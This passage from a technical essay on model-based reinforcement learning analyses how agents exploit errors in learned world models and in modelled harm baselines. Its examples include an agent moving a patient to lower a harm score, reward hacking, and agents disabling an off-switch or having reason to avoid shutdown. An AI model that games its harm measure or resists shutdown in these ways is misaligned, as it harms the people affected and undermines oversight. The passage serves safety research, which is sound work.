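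This calculation can guide the choice of rollout length, but it offers little assurance of safety even at the best length. With ε_π = 0.05, ε′ = 0.025 and r = 1, the loss term is 10 without the model and 8.3 with seven-step rollouts, while the largest possible return is only 10.

The practical method, model-based policy optimization, replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones. It repeatedly draws real states from the records, runs the current policy for k simulated steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. A randomly chosen member of an ensemble predicts each step, so different models can contribute to one rollout. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment and adding to the records. Janner and colleagues report that the method learned from less real data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. It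 also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed completely. They conclude that ensembles and short rollouts together are enough to prevent model exploitation. Their experiments support this for simulated tasks with a steady supply of new real data.

The method now appears in textbooks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical ratio of 5 to 20 simulated transitions for each real one, and describes the real ones as essential for limiting model bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed scheme with one that estimates where the model is reliable and adjusts the rollouts to match.

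Short rollouts are less useful for estimating harm, because a harm that appears after 50 steps doesn't show up in a five-step rollout. The training algorithm has to account for it with a value function, which is a learned estimate of all later reward and can also be wrong. A baseline that follows the default policy from the start of an episode needs a long rollout. The agent has taken other actions since then, so the real states it has just recorded may be far from those the default policy would have reached. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this problem because it branches from the agent's current state, but a short comparison from that state misses delayed effects, as in the off-switch example of Turner and colleagues.

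### A planner with little measured exploitation

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested whether a new planner exploits errors in its learned model and found little exploitation. At each real step, the planner uses the model to plan several steps ahead, takes only the first action, and then plans again. It starts from five action sequences proposed by a trained policy and improves each by one gradient step. One version uses a world model from Dreamer, a family of methods that train policies on simulated experience, and looks 15 steps ahead. It evaluates the model 75 times per real step, compared with 120,000 times for two earlier planners.

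The test compared the predicted and actual returns of a trained policy on a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright. The differences were quite small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the prediction horizon was short enough and that replanning at every step helped to compensate for model errors. The light search probably contributed too. In a separate analysis, they hypothesise that their planner stays close to the trained policy's actions, which makes it less likely to query the model in unfamiliar states.

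Thirty episodes of one task can't show that exploitation is rare in general, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate. In some environments, a longer horizon or more optimisation steps made performance worse, which they say may be due to an inaccurate model. They also studied an existing planner, TD-MPC2, on a much more complex task in which a simulated dog learns to run. Its value function overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them by the end. Episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns under all three methods of choosing actions that they tested.

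The experiments together suggest that exploitation depends on how the agent uses the model as well as on how accurate the model is. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, partly because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They describe a robot whose model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and the robot may have no time left to stop.

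Wang and colleagues distinguish between using a model to plan, to train a policy on simulated experience, and to evaluate a policy. Computing a harm score is an example of the third use. They point out that an evaluation is informative only if the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test. An agent that trains in a world model and then computes its harm score with the same model fails this condition, because the errors the policy learned to exploit also affect its score. Wang and colleagues also observe that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in something that matters for safety, so a model that retains only what it needs to predict reward may lack the information needed for a harm score.

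### Two models that rank policies in opposite order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) provides a theory of when exploitation is avoidable. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let T be the real transition model and T′ the learned one, and write J_T(π) for the return of policy π under T. The two models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

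J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model. The definition concerns the order of policies, not the size of the errors. A model that overstates every return by 10 still ranks all policies correctly, but a model with much smaller errors may rank some pairs incorrectly.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same return. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions.

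The proof compares the gradients of the return in the two models at each policy. A gradient is the direction in which adjusting the policy increases the return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some adjustment increases the return in one model and lowers it in the other. A small step along this adjustment and a small step the opposite way give two policies that the models rank in opposite order. To avoid such a pair, the gradients must point in the same direction at every policy in the open set. Because a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement on a small region extends to all policies, so the two models must rank every policy identically.

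Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within some margin of the best return, however small. It also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies. It does not apply to a finite list of policies. In the paper's example, one policy earns the full reward in every state, another earns it in one of two states, and a third earns none. The three rank in the same order under every possible transition model, so exploitation cannot occur. The paper does not find general conditions under which a finite list is safe.

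The same theorem covers reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the reward the designer wrote down and badly on the one the designer intended. If a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, one can construct a wrong reward function that also reverses it under the true transition model. The converse is false, because in some tasks the transition model doesn't affect any policy's return.

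Training can improve the policy even when reversed pairs exist. A small step along the model's gradient increases the true return wherever that gradient is less than 90 degrees from the gradient of the true return. Such regions also contain reversed pairs, but training does not move from the better policy in a pair to the worse one. In the earlier example with a single number x, the two gradients point the same way until x = 1 and in opposite directions from there to x = 4, so training improves the policy at first and makes it worse only if it continues past x = 1.

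### The safe horizon

Many reversed pairs will also be harmless because the differences in return are tiny. The paper therefore defines a weaker property with a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, each model prefers a different policy by more than ε. With this definition, a guarantee is possible. It requires rewards between 0 and 1, and a bound δ on the model's error. This δ is the total variation distance between the real and predicted next states, taken at the state and action where it is largest. No pair of policies is then ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

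H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The proof depends on a known bound on how far a policy's return can differ between two models. For an effective horizon h, the difference is at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

A pair of policies can be ε-exploitable only if the errors in their two returns add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so no pair is ε-exploitable when B is no larger than ε. In the worked case, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which equals the tolerance.

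A simple example in the paper shows that no better guarantee is possible from δ alone. A person receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad state, which is permanent. In reality, the first of two actions always keeps the person in the good state, and the second moves them to the bad state with probability δ at each step. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. Always taking the first action therefore gives a return exactly B higher than always taking the second, but the model ranks the second policy higher. The table shows how B grows with the effective horizon, which equals the largest possible return.

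| Effective horizon | Largest reversal, δ = 0.01 | Largest reversal, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 3.19 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 49.7 | 9.0 |

While hδ is small, the reversal grows roughly as h²δ, so doubling the horizon allows a reversal about four times as large. The paper therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 steps instead of 11 in the worked case. At a tolerance of 1, a safe horizon of 100 steps requires a model error of about one in 10,000.

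Typical errors may do much less damage than the worst case. The paper compares the bound with actual reversals in a task with three states and an effective horizon of 10. For one pair of models with δ = 0.81, the largest actual reversal is 0.66 and the bound is 8.79. For another with δ = 0.64, the figures are 4.35 and 8.52. A computer search through random models found these two pairs, so they are only a rough guide to models that a network learns from data.

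The guarantee is difficult to use because δ covers every state and action, including those that no recorded policy reached, so nobody can measure it from records alone. A designer can estimate Janner and colleagues' ε_m from data because it is an average over the recorded states, but the bound then needs an extra term for the change in policy. In either case, the designer has to assume something about unfamiliar states.

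A shorter horizon also reduces the weight given to later harm. At an effective horizon of 11, a reward or harm 50 steps in the future has a weight of less than 1%, so an agent could stay within the safe horizon and still cause serious harm later.

### When one of the policies is the default

The theory applies directly to harm if the reward measures the welfare of the person affected and one of the two policies is the default. The average harm of a policy π is then J(default) − J(π). If π is harmful on average but the learned model reverses the ranking of the two policies, the model predicts an improvement.

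In the example with two states, suppose the default is a standard treatment that keeps patients healthy, and the new treatment carries a 1% risk of permanent illness at each step. The model assigns this risk to the standard treatment instead, so its estimate of the chance of illness at each step is off by at most one percentage point in any state. At an effective horizon of 11, the new treatment appears to bring a benefit of 1 but actually causes a harm of 1. At a horizon of 100, the apparent benefit and the true harm are both 49.7, about half of the largest possible return.

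The impossibility theorem proves that some pair of policies is reversed, but the default may not be part of any reversed pair. For example, if the default's true return is far below every candidate's, a fairly accurate model is unlikely to rank it above any of them. A reversal involving the default is more likely when the default is already good, as standard medical practice often is, because many candidates are only slightly better or worse.

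The safe-horizon guarantee covers every pair of policies, including any policy paired with the default. In the worked case, a policy predicted to beat the default by more than 1 cannot actually be worse by more than 1. The guarantee does not limit the harm of a policy with a smaller predicted benefit. Each of the two predicted returns may be wrong by up to 1, so the error bounds allow a policy with a predicted benefit of 0.5 to do an average harm of 1.5. Ruling out any average harm would require a predicted benefit of at least 2B, which is 2 in this case, out of a largest possible return of 11. This rule would reject many policies that are actually beneficial.

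Both results concern average returns, not harm to individuals. A transition model gives only the probabilities of outcomes under each action and doesn't specify the coupling. So even a model with δ = 0, which ranks every policy correctly at any horizon, could be combined with a wrong coupling. A harmful treatment, such as treatment 2 in the example of Richens and colleagues, could then get a harm score of zero.

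## How errors in the baseline lower a harm score

An error in the modelled baseline can lower a harm score in four ways. It can lower the scores of all actions by the same amount, or it can put the baseline so low that the formula counts real harm as zero. It can differ between states, so the agent can lower its score by moving to a state where the model wrongly expects things to go badly. It can also come from records that the agent's own actions have distorted. All four follow arithmetically from the definitions of harm. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a modelled harm penalty and then measured the errors in its baseline, so nobody knows how often each occurs in practice.

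### An error that all actions share

For example, an agent might maximise task reward minus twice the harm it does. Action A earns a task reward of 5 and leaves a person with a welfare of 10. Action B earns 8 and leaves the person with a welfare of 6. Under the default, the person would have had a welfare of 10, so A does no harm and B does 4 units. The true scores are 5 − 2 × 0 = 5 for A and 8 − 2 × 4 = 0 for B.

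Suppose the model puts the baseline at 6, and harm is simply the baseline minus the outcome. The modelled harm is then −4 for A and 0 for B, so their scores are 13 and 8. Both scores have risen by 8, which is the error of 4 multiplied by the harm weight of 2, and A still wins by 5. The baseline shifts every score by the same amount, so an error in it cannot change their order.

An error in the baseline can change what the agent does if the designer uses harm as a limit, as in a safety specification that caps expected harm. Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest task reward whose harm is at most 1. With the true baseline, only A passes. With any modelled baseline of 7 or less, B also passes, and the agent chooses it for its higher reward.

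The error also matters if the agent can follow the default, because the default has zero harm relative to itself in every model. Suppose action C has a task reward of 3 and an outcome of 6. Its true score is 3 − 8 = −5, so the agent should follow the default of doing nothing, which scores 0. If the model underestimates the baseline as 6, C scores 3 and the agent chooses it. Underestimating the baseline makes the other actions look better relative to the default, without changing their order.

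### Harm that the formula counts as zero

Richens and colleagues use a truncated formula, which replaces negative harm with zero. With the modelled baseline at 6, A now scores 5 and B scores 8, so the agent chooses B, whose 4 units of harm are counted as zero. Under the plain difference, A kept its lead because it got credit for leaving the person 4 units above the modelled baseline, but truncation removes that credit.

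Some side-effect penalties use the absolute difference instead, so any departure from the baseline raises the penalty. Attainable utility preservation does this, while relative reachability truncates the difference. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can combine either choice with either measure. The table gives the scores of A and B under all three rules.

| Modelled baseline | Plain difference | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
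|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | A 5, B 0 | A 5, B 0 | A 5, B 0 |
| 8 | A 9, B 4 | A 5, B 4 | A 1, B 4 |
| 6 | A 13, B 8 | A 5, B 8 | A −3, B 8 |

Under the truncated rule, B overtakes A once the modelled baseline falls below 7.5. Under the absolute rule, B overtakes A once it falls below 8.75, because that rule also penalizes the agent for leaving the person better off than the modelled baseline.

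A larger harm weight can offset an error in the baseline only if the modelled baseline, b, is above 6. In that range, B beats A under the truncated rule whenever the weight is less than 3/(b − 6). At the correct baseline of 10, any weight above 0.75 makes the agent choose A. At 7 the weight must exceed 3, and at 6.1 it must exceed 30. At 6 or below, no weight is large enough because the modelled harm of B is zero.

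The plain difference does better on these numbers, but it treats a large benefit to one person as compensation for harm to another, which harm aversion was meant to prevent. The absolute difference did better than the truncated one when Krakovna and colleagues tested an environment in which an agent can disable its off-switch, with inaction from the start as the baseline. The truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch, and the absolute versions did not. The agent is off in the baseline, so staying on increases what it can do, and a truncated penalty ignores increases. They also warn that penalising increases can stop an agent from making desirable changes.

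A truncated score can be too low even if the predicted baseline is right on average. Suppose half of a group of patients would have reached a welfare of 14 under the default and half would have reached 6, and a new treatment brings everyone to 10. The treatment does 14 − 10 = 4 units of harm to each patient in the first half and none to the others, so the average harm is 2. If a model predicts the average baseline of 10 for every patient, the computed harm is 0. Models trained to minimise squared error tend to predict such averages.

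In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. An agent is in a room with a vase, and 10% of the time a person walks in and knocks the vase over. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in all others. It therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over possible occasions. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

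### Moving to a state with a worse predicted default

So far the baseline has been a single prediction. A stepwise baseline makes a new prediction from the agent's current state at each step, so it has a separate error for every state the agent can reach.

Suppose the agent treats a patient in a hospital's north ward and can move the patient to the south ward, which reduces the task reward by 1. Under standard care, the default, the patient's welfare would be 10 in either ward. The model has few records from the south ward and predicts a welfare of only 6 there. If the patient stays in the north ward, the agent's best choice is A, with a score of 5. If the patient moves, B has a modelled harm of zero and a total score of 8 − 1 = 7. The agent therefore moves the patient and chooses B, but the true score is −1.

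This example needs two things besides the model's error. The errors must differ between states, and the move itself must not add to the harm score. A training rule that Richens and colleagues sketch for sequential medical decisions meets the second condition. It defines the harm of each step as

h(a, s, s′) = E[ max(0, R(ā, s, S*) − R(a, s, s′)) | a, s, s′ ]

where s is the patient's current state, s′ the next state, S* the state to which the default action ā would have led instead, and R the reward for that one step. Moving a patient between wards adds no harm if the patient is equally well that day in both. An agent could exploit this rule even with a perfect model, by bringing the patient into a state where standard care really does work badly. Errors in the model add states in which standard care only appears to work badly.

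As with any choice among noisy estimates, the error that the agent can find grows with the number of states it can reach.

Rollouts remove much of the advantage. Let D(s) be the final welfare that the model predicts if the agent follows the default from state s onwards. With full rollouts, the harm of a step from one state to the next is the fall in D. If nothing is random and harm is the plain difference, the total over an episode of T steps is

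[D(s₀) − D(s₁)] + [D(s₁) − D(s₂)] + … + [D(s_{T−1}) − D(s_T)] = D(s₀) − D(s_T)

Every prediction for an intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so its error cancels. In the hospital example, the move to the south ward now counts as 10 − 6 = 4 units of harm, and B adds no more. The total score is 8 − 1 − 2 × 4 = −1, which is correct. Truncating the harm at each step can only increase the total harm, so it doesn't bring the advantage back.

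Moving the patient therefore lowers the harm score only if the comparison stops before the predicted bad outcome, or if the model's prediction changes after the move. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time step, which misses any effect after that step. Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing them at every later step, with gradually decreasing weights. In principle this catches the later effects, but it requires longer predictions.

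Full rollouts still leave a problem if the task requires the agent to pass through the badly modelled state. Suppose the patient has to go to the south ward for a scan. The agent incurs the penalty for the move whatever it does next. Once the patient is there, a truncated score gives 5 to A and 8 to B, so the agent chooses the harmful action. The open door in Krakovna and colleagues' example has the same effect, but there the model is right about the broken vase.

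### Changing the data behind the baseline

A learned baseline depends on records of what happens under the default, and the agent's actions can affect which records exist. Suppose half of all patients are mild cases who would reach a welfare of 14 without treatment, and half are severe cases who would reach 6, so the average baseline is 10. If the agent treats every mild case and leaves some severe cases untreated, every untreated patient in the records reaches 6. If the records do not include severity, a model refitted to them predicts 6 for everybody. Action B, which brings everyone to 6, then appears harmless, although it does 8 units of harm to each mild case.

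Recording severity would show that the model has no data on untreated mild cases, but the model would still need an assumed outcome for them. In their experiments on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the baseline from the agent's own experience of doing nothing. For states where the agent had no such experience, they assumed that doing nothing would leave the state unchanged. For a patient who starts at 6 and would recover to 14 untreated, this assumption sets the baseline at 6. The error would last until the agent left such a patient alone.

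They report that this estimate gave similar results to an exact baseline, which is mildly reassuring. But the baseline mattered in only one environment, the restaurant with the conveyor belt. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode, and with one it never did. A version that used a neural network did so 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. The agents had also probably tried doing nothing in most states of these small environments, because they began by acting at random, and a hospital cannot collect data that way.

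An agent can spoil the baseline data without planning to, but only if a selection process favours the result. An algorithm that treats the harm model as fixed while it updates the policy gives the policy no credit for changing the model. But if a developer refits the baseline every month and keeps whichever policy has the lowest harm score, policies that happen to spoil the data will tend to be kept. People who are paid for results measured against a modelled baseline can distort its data in the same way, and may do so deliberately.

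### Starting the default early or late

The agent's actions cannot change a baseline of inaction from the start of the episode, so all policies share the same baseline error. This avoids the problem in the hospital example but requires predicting further ahead. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong and later steps never correct the mistake, a prediction 50 steps ahead is wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a prediction five steps ahead. A stepwise baseline with short rollouts needs only the shorter prediction, but the agent can influence that baseline, and it misses delayed effects.

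Inaction from the start also rewards offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions, while stepwise inaction does not. Krakovna and colleagues argue that neither is right in every case. The agent in the door example should close the door, because it opened it only to leave the house. The agent that rescued the vase should not put it back on the belt, because saving it was the purpose of the task.

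Krakovna and colleagues use inaction from the start as the baseline and rely on the task reward to make the distinction. The designer rewards the agent at every step at which the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it off the belt. If that reward exceeds the penalty for differing from the baseline, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. They consider this a fair demand on the designer, who has to specify the task anyway.

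Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this solution. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that occur after the task is complete. Second, many tasks have no distinct completed state, and the agent earns reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

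One compromise is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline contains an intact vase, so putting it back on the belt would depart from the baseline. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. It also gives the agent some influence over the baseline again, because its behaviour determines when the baseline restarts and from what state. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and forbidding the agent to undo those consequences but no others. The designer would then need a second model, which could also contain errors.

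Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and doing nothing is not safe for an agent driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that it filters out events the agent did not cause. They noted an awkward consequence in their earlier paper. On a winding road, a car will crash whenever its driver does nothing, so an agent that drives the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The baseline correctly predicts the crash but hides the harm from the spill. For a harm score, this is a strong reason to use competent standard practice as the default wherever someone can define it.

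Both baselines also work badly in chaotic environments, where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, so almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent to do nothing unless the designer lowers the penalty weight enough for it to act, at which point they expect the penalty to be too weak to prevent side effects. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the default, rather than two particular histories. This would make the penalty less sensitive to chance events but worse at measuring harm. The two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example have the same survival rate, so comparing probabilities would not distinguish between them.

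### Objectives that use the user's original opinions

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to check whether an agent could gain from influencing a variable such as a baseline. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation in which giving the variable the value it would have had under a different decision would change the expected utility. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, a control incentive is possible if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility.

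The test covers a single decision, so we apply it here by treating the choice of a whole policy as that decision. If the baseline is inaction from the start and the model is fixed, there is no path from the policy to the baseline. With stepwise inaction, the policy affects the state, which affects the baseline, which affects the score. If the agent's behaviour produces the training data, there is another path from the policy to the baseline, through the records and the model. A path means only that an incentive can exist, and the incentive's strength depends on the numerical values involved.

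Carey and colleagues apply the test to a social media system that selects posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a model predicts from each user's original opinions. Changing a user's opinions then no longer improves the system's score, though the posts can still change opinions as a side effect.

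The proposal replaces a real quantity with a modelled baseline, and it fails if the model cannot separate opinions from other things that change along with them. Such variables have mutual information, which means that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a video service could show new users either chess videos or poker videos. The poker videos give users a taste for gambling and also teach them the rules of poker. Afterwards, 30% of the poker viewers click on advertisements for poker sites, compared with 10% of the chess viewers.

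The designer now wants to know how many users would click if they had watched the poker videos but kept their original taste for gambling. The records contain no such users, so two models can fit the data perfectly and still disagree. The first attributes the extra clicks to the new taste and predicts 10%, while the second attributes them to knowledge of the rules and predicts 30%. If the service uses the second model, showing poker videos still scores best, as if the designer had never changed the objective. A manipulation score that compared real clicks with this baseline would be zero, instead of the 20 percentage points it would be with the first model.

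More data may not help much. Perhaps a few users learn poker from the videos without acquiring a taste for gambling, but they are unusual, and the prediction for everyone else would depend on them. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for the one in question. They suggest a prediction model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data in which each user saw only one post. But posts are often not independent, and limiting the data to one post per user would discard most of what a real service collects.

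### The closest experiments

Turner and colleagues, and Krakovna and colleagues in their first paper, used a perfect model to compute inaction baselines, so their experiments do not show how agents respond to baseline errors. Richens and colleagues expect misspecified models to cause problems for harm-averse agents, but they did not test this.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences change in response to what a recommender shows them. They trained a model to predict those changes from records of past interactions. Their baseline is the natural shift in preferences, which they approximate by the shift that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. They treat this shift as safe, and they trained a recommender with a penalty for departing from it.

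The learned model predicted preference shifts almost as well as the true dynamics of the simulation. By the paper's measure, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement did 35% worse than one that considered only immediate engagement, which did 40% worse than the penalised recommender. Scores computed with the learned model correlated with scores computed from the true dynamics. This is good evidence that a modelled baseline can be useful. But a correlation across policies does not show whether a policy trained to reduce the penalty does so partly by finding errors in the baseline.

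The penalty's formula would allow that. Carroll and colleagues describe each item x and each user's preferences u as lists of numbers, and measure engagement by the product x·u. The distance from the baseline, summed over time steps, is the average of

x·u − x·u_safe

where u holds the preferences that the recommender induces and u_safe those the user would have had naturally. If the model's estimate of u_safe is wrong by δ, the distance comes out too low by x·δ. The natural preferences do not depend on the recommender, but this error does, because the recommender chooses x. If the model overestimates a user's natural interest in celebrity news by 0.5, for example, each item purely about celebrities lowers the measured distance by 0.5, while an item about gardening leaves it unchanged. A baseline that the agent cannot influence therefore produces an equal error for all policies only if it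 enters every score as the same number.

More recent work on counterfactual world models has other aims. *Look Back* (2026) uses such a model to work out how much credit each action deserves for later reward. Its "baseline" is a reference value for training updates, not a standard of harm.

An experimenter could run the missing experiment in a simulator by training an agent against a learned baseline, then replaying each episode under the default with the same random numbers to find the true baseline. If the learned baseline is further below the true one for the trained agent than for an untrained agent, training has selected for baseline errors.

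## Why observation cannot correct some baseline errors

Taking an action reveals errors in the forecast of its effects, such as an underestimated allergy rate. It does not reveal errors in the forecast of what would otherwise have happened, because a treated patient does not also go through the same illness untreated. Comparing groups of treated and untreated patients can correct an error in the average baseline, but however many patients the groups contain, it cannot correct an error in the coupling between each patient's treated and untreated outcomes.

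### What a comparison group repairs

A randomised trial assigns patients to the treatment or the default at random. The two groups then have the same mix of patients on average, so the untreated group's survival rate estimates what the treated group's would have been without treatment. In an earlier example, a model predicted 30% survival without treatment when the real figure was 50%. In an untreated group of 100 patients, about 50 would survive, give or take 5, rather than the predicted 30, so the error would be obvious.

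A deployed agent could keep a permanent comparison group by following the default in a small random share of cases. The share must be random because leaving only severe cases untreated, for example, would bias the baseline data. The agent must also follow the default for as long as the baseline does. For a baseline of inaction from the start, that means the whole episode. For a stepwise baseline, the agent must switch to the default at random in every kind of state it visits. Following the default does harm in any case where it is worse than what the agent would have done.

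Even a well-run trial may not describe the patients whom the agent treats later. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives the example of TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs made up of two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two sub-studies differed in important ways at the start, and results for the same drug differed between the sub-studies. Dawid and Senn think it may still be reasonable to carry over the direction of an average effect from a trial to a new patient, even if not its exact size.

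### Three models that fit the same trial

Suppose a trial is large and representative enough to leave no doubt that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, the rates for treatment 2 in the example of Richens and colleagues. Let h be the share of patients who would live without treatment but die with it. The two rates and h determine the other three shares. Since 50% live without treatment, 0.5 − h live either way. Since 20% die with treatment, 0.2 − h die either way. The remaining 0.3 + h live only if treated. No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

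| | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Lives only if untreated (harm) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lives only if treated (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dies either way | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Survival rate untreated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Survival rate treated | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first model the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, while in the last, everyone who dies under treatment would have lived without it. All three models predict the trial's results perfectly, and a larger trial would only confirm the same two rates.

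For any survival rates q without treatment and p with it, the same reasoning gives

max(0, q − p) ≤ h ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

which agrees with the bounds that Dawid and Senn derive. The width of this interval is the smallest of the four probabilities p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q. If only 1% of treated patients die, for example, the interval is at most 0.01 wide. That may sound negligible, but at a harm weight of 100, which Richens and colleagues used for drug doses, it changes the score by as much as the difference between survival and death.

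The interval shrinks to a point only if the outcome is certain under at least one of the two actions. Suppose a test could identify the patients who are allergic to treatment 2. They all die if treated, so their treated outcome is certain. If half of the allergic patients in the untreated group survive, harm among allergic patients is exactly 0.5. Patients without the allergy all survive treatment, so harm among them is 0. Harm in the whole population is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But with such a test, a doctor could withhold treatment 2 from allergic patients, and survival would rise to 0.9. Dawid and Senn similarly argue that in the special cases where extra data fix the probability of harm exactly, knowing the patient's relevant trait would settle the decision without any measure of harm.

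Some outcomes allow an almost direct comparison. In a crossover trial, each person takes both drugs on different days in a random order. Dawid and Senn describe a repeated crossover study of two formulations of a drug, which found no evidence that their relative uptake varied from person to person. This design works only if people respond the same way from one day to the next, and it cannot work for death or any other permanent change.

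### How a model settles on one number

A structural causal model gives a single harm score where the trial leaves a range, because the model's rules for how the noise term U affects survival fix h. Suppose U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, an untreated patient lives if U is below 0.5, and a treated patient lives if U is below 0.8. Everyone who would live untreated would also live treated, so h = 0. Suppose instead that a treated patient lives if U is above 0.2. The survival rate under treatment is still 80%, but patients with U below 0.2 would live untreated and die treated, so h = 0.2.

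*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result. One can use a generative model to infer which noise value would have produced an observed outcome, then reuse that value under another action. But one can also relabel the noise separately for each action in a way that changes the counterfactuals without changing the probability of any observable outcome. Even a perfect fit to the data therefore cannot show whether a noise value represents the same patient, or the same gust of wind, under both actions, so more data or a larger network does not help.

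Designers usually settle the value of h with an assumption. Under monotonicity, a treatment that raises the survival rate never kills anyone who would have lived, so h is at the bottom of its range. Independence between the two outcomes gives h = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed the Gumbel-max model, a popular rule for categorical outcomes. It draws a random number for each possible outcome from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, adds the logarithm of that outcome's probability, and selects the outcome with the highest total. To replay the event under another action, it keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities. The rule is appealing because an outcome can only change to one that the new action has made relatively more likely.

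With two outcomes, however, the Gumbel-max rule reduces to a single threshold, like the first rule for U above. It therefore gives a harm score of 0 to any treatment that raises average survival. Treatment 2 would score 0 although its true harm is 0.1, and so would every other treatment with the same two rates, whatever its true harm.

An arbitrary coupling is harmless for some purposes, such as assigning credit to actions, as *Look Back* does. When a designer cannot obtain pairs of outcomes that share the same noise, *Look Back* trains an ordinary diffusion model, infers the noise behind an observed event, and generates a new event from that noise with a different action. The method's training updates are correct on average with any causal model that matches the environment's transition probabilities, and a poor choice among these models only makes the updates noisier. In a game where a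 dinosaur jumps over obstacles, agents trained this way hit 3.77% of obstacles, and agents trained with the ordinary world model hit 7.89%. The second rate varied so much across the 15 training runs (a standard deviation of 14 points) that the difference in averages is weak evidence of an improvement.

The coupling matters for harm because the average of a truncated difference, unlike that of a plain one, depends on which outcomes go together.

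### Selection for a favourable coupling

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 treatments, each with the same two survival rates and a true harm of 0.1. The model's structure gives each treatment an independent harm score drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2. The lowest of the 100 scores averages 0.2/101, or about 0.002, so the agent can choose a treatment that appears almost harmless. As predicted, 80% of its patients survive, but one patient in ten dies who would have lived untreated.

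When random errors cause the optimizer's curse, the designer can find the mistake by making a fresh estimate of the chosen option. Here, a fresh trial would not change the score, because the model already predicts both survival rates correctly. Shrinking the scores towards a prior would help only if the designer had a sound prior for h, and there is no record of past harm from which to estimate one.

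In this example, the bounds ensure that no harm score is too low by more than 0.2, however many treatments the agent considers. But the harm weight multiplies any remaining error, so at λ = 10 the harm-penalised utility of a treatment with these survival rates could be anything from 0.8 to −1.2, while the default scores 0.5.

The problem gets worse if one training process adjusts both the policy and the world model to lower the harm score. Moving h from 0.1 to 0 lowers the score without changing how well the model fits the data, so any pressure towards low scores will push h to the bottom of the interval. Training the harm model separately removes this pressure, but the model's structure still fixes h arbitrarily.

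### Replaying events in a simulator

Physics can sometimes supply the missing assumption. In *Counterfactual World Models*, the main example is a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. The method predicts where the boat would have gone on another heading as

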